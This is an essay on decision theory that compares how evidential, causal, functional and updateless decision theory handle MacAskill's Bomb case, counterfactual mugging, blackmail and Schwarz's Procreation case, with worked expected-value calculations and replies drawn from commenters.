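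Confidence about one's own choice can also lead an EDT agent to choose badly. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and reverse her choice, and she would then need a $1,000 medical check. Suppose she believes that she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck. Under EDT, taking it is then worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so EDT recommends the $1, and her belief turns out to be true. CDT and FDT recommend the $100, because neither treats her choice as affecting whether a ray strikes.

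### Choosing a policy without updating

Instead of binding the agent, a defender could change EDT to evaluate policies. This helps only if the agent uses her probabilities from before she received the letter. If she first conditions on having received it, the policy of paying implies that she has no termites and the policy of refusing implies that she does, so EDT still recommends paying.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) has a similar result for the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the box first. When the agent evaluates complete policies at the start, looking and then taking one box is as good as taking one box without looking. But an agent who evaluates her options again after looking will abandon the first policy.

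Choosing by the earlier probabilities therefore amounts to giving up updating, and it makes EDT a form of UDT. The agent refuses to pay when the termite letter arrives, pays the active predictor, leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box, and hands over $100 in counterfactual mugging.

Under the other two defenses, she still updates on the letter. One removes her later choice, and under the other she accepts that she should pay. An evidentialist who accepts this can reply, as DiGiovanni does in similar cases, that she is no longer in the position she was in before the letter arrived. This view is consistent, but an honest predictor who knows that she holds it can collect $1,000 from her whenever she has no termites.

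## A bomb you can see in the box

The homeowner who refuses to pay after getting the termite letter loses nothing that paying could have got her, but in a case by the philosopher William MacAskill, an agent who follows FDT dies. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes someone who must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take. It put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that she would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing there. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. It left a note saying that it predicted "right" and so planted the bomb. She has a happy life, and she is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation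 or any later prediction.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the bomb.

This assumes that the predictor simulated her response to seeing a bomb. Wei Dai points out in a comment on the post that the simulation might have seen an empty left box. It would then have taken that box, and her response to a bomb would not have affected the prediction. UDT would recommend the right box, and there would be no dispute. So suppose that the simulation did see a bomb.

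Let L be the value of her life in dollars. Before she looks, her two policies compare like this:

| What she would do on seeing a bomb | What nearly always happens | What happens once in 10²⁴ cases | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | The left box is empty, and she takes it for free | She sees a bomb and burns to death | L / 10²⁴ |
| Take the right box | She sees a bomb and pays $100 | The left box is empty, and she takes it for free | Almost exactly $100 |

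The first policy is better if L is below 10²⁶ dollars, about a trillion times the world's annual economic output. FDT gives the same figures.

FDT's advice depends on how rare the predictor's mistakes are. If the agent's life is worth $10 million, FDT recommends the right box once the error rate exceeds one in 100,000. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a milder result of this kind. In their example, a blackmailer will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, and she targets only people she expects to pay. If she misjudges 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing even to someone who has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer misjudged them. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and FDT would recommend paying.

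### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill objects that the agent already knows she is in the one case in 10²⁴ and isn't choosing a policy in advance. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks every plausible decision theory has to satisfy this principle, and FDT doesn't.

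Someone might object that nobody should be completely certain of what she sees. MacAskill replies that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. But when the predictor errs this rarely, near-certainty isn't enough for his verdict on EDT. That verdict again depends on how her chance of misperceiving the boxes compares with the predictor's chance of error. If her life is worth $10 million, EDT recommends the right-hand box only if her chance of hallucinating is below about one in 10¹⁹.

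The principle also rules out less alarming choices, such as leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. Several commenters on MacAskill's post point out that it also forbids the selfish hitchhiker from paying her driver. Anyone who thinks she should pay has therefore already rejected the principle, though a causal theorist who thinks she should keep the money can still accept it.

### Judging by the odds beforehand

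Abram Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who accepts a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in her favor, loses, and calls the bet irrational. Another commenter, Vaniver, compares the complaint to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed. On this view, FDT looks bad only because MacAskill picks out the predictor's one error and ignores all the cases in which the same policy saves $100.

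But the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew what would happen, while the agent chooses after seeing the bomb. She is more like a passenger who notices that a wing is missing and boards anyway. The comparisons show that taking the left box is a good *plan*. They show that it is also a good *act* only if we assume that she should keep judging her options by the odds she had before she looked.

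Demski defends this assumption. He thinks a decision problem should include some process that puts agents into the situation, and that we should judge agents by how well they do over the whole process. MacAskill's description includes such a process, because it gives the predictor's error rate. If we deleted the predictor and left only a bomb and a $100 fee, UDT would recommend paying. CDT and EDT treat the problem as the same with or without the predictor. The critic can still ask why the process should matter to someone who already knows which situation she is in.

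MacAskill also argues that advance evaluation leads to silly choices in ordinary life. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He says she should choose avocado if she goes by her earlier probabilities. Demski replies that the best policy by those probabilities was to choose whichever she turned out to prefer. This seems right. Judging policies by earlier probabilities leads to a different choice than updating does only when what she would do after one observation affects what happens after another, or affects whether she makes the observation at all.

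Another commenter blames the reaction to Bomb on people's poor intuitions about tiny chances of horrible outcomes, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. With a 1% error rate, the policy of taking the left box then costs $10 on average and the other policy $99. Taking the left box is less shocking here, but someone who sees the fine and still takes that box pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. So the bias can explain how strongly people react to Bomb, but it isn't a reply to MacAskill's principle.

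### Whether the person looking at the bomb is real

As with the transparent boxes, the agent may wonder whether she is the predictor's simulation, since a real person disposed to take the left box almost never sees a bomb. Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, concludes that she is almost certainly the simulation and should take the left box, which saves the real person $100. If the predictor didn't use a simulation, he thinks she should take the right box.

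This reply again works only if the simulation is conscious and the agent cares about the real person. Dai considers someone who cares only about herself, whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so nothing is at stake for her. If she is real, taking the left box kills her. She should therefore take the right box. UDT can't represent such values, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me." Dai concedes that Bomb works as an objection to UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly have values like these. Another commenter notes that even this person would have wanted to bind herself to the left box before opening her eyes. Dai agrees, but has no answer for someone who says she didn't bind herself.

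A defender quoted in the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory* tries to make the argument without a simulation. The defender suggests that the agent may be hypothetical, a person the predictor considers but who never exists, and that her choice determines whether she is real. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

### MacAskill's objections to the theory behind the advice

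MacAskill's other objections concern logical dependence, on which FDT's advice in Bomb relies. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by arguing that if the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure, one-boxing must be right in Newcomb's problem. MacAskill argues that most predictors wouldn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT then recommends two boxes, although the intuition in favor of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on the predictor's method. Neal adds that if the fact that one-boxers end up richer counts against CDT here, it counts equally against FDT. Many defenders accept two-boxing in this case, since nobody's decision procedure controls her nationality, but then they can't appeal to the wealth of one-boxers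 in general.

MacAskill also argues that FDT has implausible jumps. He describes a series of cases that starts with a lesion that causes both one-boxing and a full box, and gradually turns the lesion into something that reasons about the agent. At some point, a tiny physical change makes FDT switch from two boxes to one. Vaniver replies that choices often switch suddenly, as when one hotel becomes slightly cheaper than another. But a traveler at the switching point is nearly indifferent between the hotels, whereas in MacAskill's series the value of one-boxing could jump by almost a million dollars. FDT can avoid this jump if the agent gradually becomes more confident that the process is running her procedure, provided there is a fact about whether it is.

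MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. If its minus sign means "negative," it is computing something different from ours, but if the sign means "positive," it is doing the same sums in different notation. He thinks no physical fact determines which. Armstrong answers that we should use whichever interpretation matters for the problem, just as we would match "two boxes" with "deux boîtes." Demski thinks we need facts about which computations are running in any case, for instance to say which organisms are suffering. He concedes that a good account must not imply that some part of the economy happens to be running the agent's decision procedure.

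### Schwarz's blackmailer and the reluctant parent

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms. One of his examples resembles Bomb with lower stakes. A very reliable blackmailer will ruin the agent by revealing a secret unless she pays $1, once. FDT can recommend refusing, because people who would refuse are seldom threatened. Schwarz calls this insane, since she has already been threatened and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." If ruin costs $1,000,000 and people who would pay are always threatened, FDT recommends refusing only if fewer than one in a million refusers are threatened. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

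Schwarz also finds it odd that FDT can favor an act because of situations in which nobody performs it. In Bomb, almost all the value of "take the left box on seeing a bomb" comes from cases where there is no bomb. He therefore thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should stop describing FDT as a theory of what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way.

In his case Procreation, a woman knows that having children would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose she is 50% confident that he did, and that a childless life is worth 100 to her, life with children 60 and never existing 0. If FDT's output were "no children," she would have only a 50% chance of existing, so the expected value of that output is 50. FDT recommends having children, which is worth 60. CDT recommends a childless life, because she already exists.

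Some commenters call the case incoherent because the father would have had the same reason to procreate only if *his* father had faced the choice too, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replies that the woman needs only some evidence about her father, and that this evidence can be misleading. Others say the comparison is unfair, since a woman whose family all followed CDT might never have been born. As in Bomb, the sides disagree about whether to count only people who actually face the choice.

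Schwarz doubts that we need FDT to get its practical benefits. An engineer could build a CDT agent with a vengeful streak, who would rather be ruined than give in, and blackmailers would avoid her. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that hardly matters, because predictors like the one in that problem practically never exist.

### Paying after the coin has landed

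In Bomb, FDT treats what the agent sees as dependent on her policy. If she would take the left box, the probability that she sees a bomb is one in 10²⁴, and otherwise it is almost 1. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, her chance of losing the fair coin toss is one half whatever her policy is. UDT has her pay $100 after losing, because being willing to do so would have earned her $10,000 had she won.

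Vladimir Nesov introduced the case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 LessWrong post. Being willing to pay is worth $4,950 before the toss, and he rules out any other reason to pay. The agent had no warning, so she couldn't commit in advance, and the offer will never be repeated. Even if there are many parallel worlds, the coin landed the same way in nearly all of them, so hardly any other version of her gets the $10,000.

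The agent who pays ranks her policies the same way whatever the coin's result, and she doesn't claim to influence the coin. By contrast, the version of timeless decision theory that Arbital describes treats the contents of a box as depending on her choice, but the coin's result as fixed.

| | Bomb | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | Left | Pay |
| Timeless decision theory, as Arbital describes it | Left | Refuse |
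| CDT and EDT, if certain of what they observe | Right | Refuse |

So paying the mugger neither requires nor follows from the view that a choice can influence observed evidence. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and it doesn't need an account of logical causation. Like FDT, it would take the left box in Bomb, so MacAskill's objection applies to both.

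*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) has an equivalent game about keeping secrets. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who understands how she thinks. He then states his probability p that the card is high, and she loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob's probability stays at 50%. But if she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high and costs her $1. Always hiding costs 25 cents per game, while showing only low cards costs 50 cents on average, so UDT has her hide even a low card. Many people will find this more sensible than paying the mugger, perhaps because they imagine her playing again.

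### Functional decision theory as advice about commitments

If the agent in Bomb could have made a binding commitment before the predictor examined her, CDT and EDT would both have recommended committing to take the left box. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents act as they would ideally have committed to act. We can therefore read FDT as a theory of which commitments are worth making, and CDT or EDT as a theory of what to do without one. An agent could resolve now to act as if she had made whatever commitments would have been best. She could do this without believing that she can influence a dead predictor or that burning to death is a good choice in itself.

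MacAskill's own alternative, global CDT, is similar. It applies CDT separately to acts, dispositions and rules, so being disposed to take the left box can be best even though actually taking it is a mistake. Demski objects that agents using CDT or EDT to choose a decision procedure for future problems would often choose FDT, while agents using FDT would keep it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, James Joyce accepts that rational advice can be inconsistent over time in this way. They think a theory can't be the correct account of rationality if it recommends that people stop using it.

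The commitment reading explains why both sides find their own answer obvious, but it leaves two difficulties. First, by CDT's standards, a general resolution, like the escrow deposit, is worth making only for the sake of predictions that it can still affect. Second, if she can't break her resolution when she sees the bomb, she has no choice left to evaluate. If she can break it, she needs a reason to keep it, and MacAskill rejects the reason that it was a good resolution to make.

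### Which earlier probabilities to use

Even someone who accepts advance evaluation has to decide how far in advance to evaluate. Commenters on Nesov's post invented a second predictor, "No-mega," who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay the mugger. Let p be the probability that the agent meets No-mega instead of the mugger. Willingness to pay is then worth $4,950(1 − p) and unwillingness is worth $10,000p, so she should be willing only if p is below about 33%.

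Now she meets the mugger and learns that she has lost the coin toss. If she uses her probabilities from just before the toss, No-mega is irrelevant and she should pay. If she uses those from before she knew whom she would meet, and p was 40%, she should refuse. Using the later probabilities means updating on the mugger's identity but not on the coin, and she needs a reason to treat the two differently. Demski uses whatever probabilities the problem gives, but nobody is given these probabilities outside a thought experiment.

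Going back to the beginning doesn't settle the matter either. Demski and Garrabrant say that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, which no real person can. Mathematics causes a further problem if the mugger uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin and the agent then calculates the digit. To keep treating both results as possible, she needs a prior that gives some probability to a false statement of arithmetic, and UDT doesn't specify how much arithmetic she should pretend not to know.

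UDT's recommendation in Bomb also depends on which probabilities the agent starts from. Suppose she once thought she might instead meet a predictor who gives $1,000 to everyone who would take the right box on seeing a bomb. If she gave that meeting a probability r, the policy of taking the right box was worth 1,000r − 100(1 − r) dollars, and the policy of taking the left box was worth almost exactly nothing. If r was above about 9%, UDT recommends that she pay the $100 and live if she starts from those earlier probabilities, but that she take the box with the bomb if she starts from the probabilities she had just before she looked.
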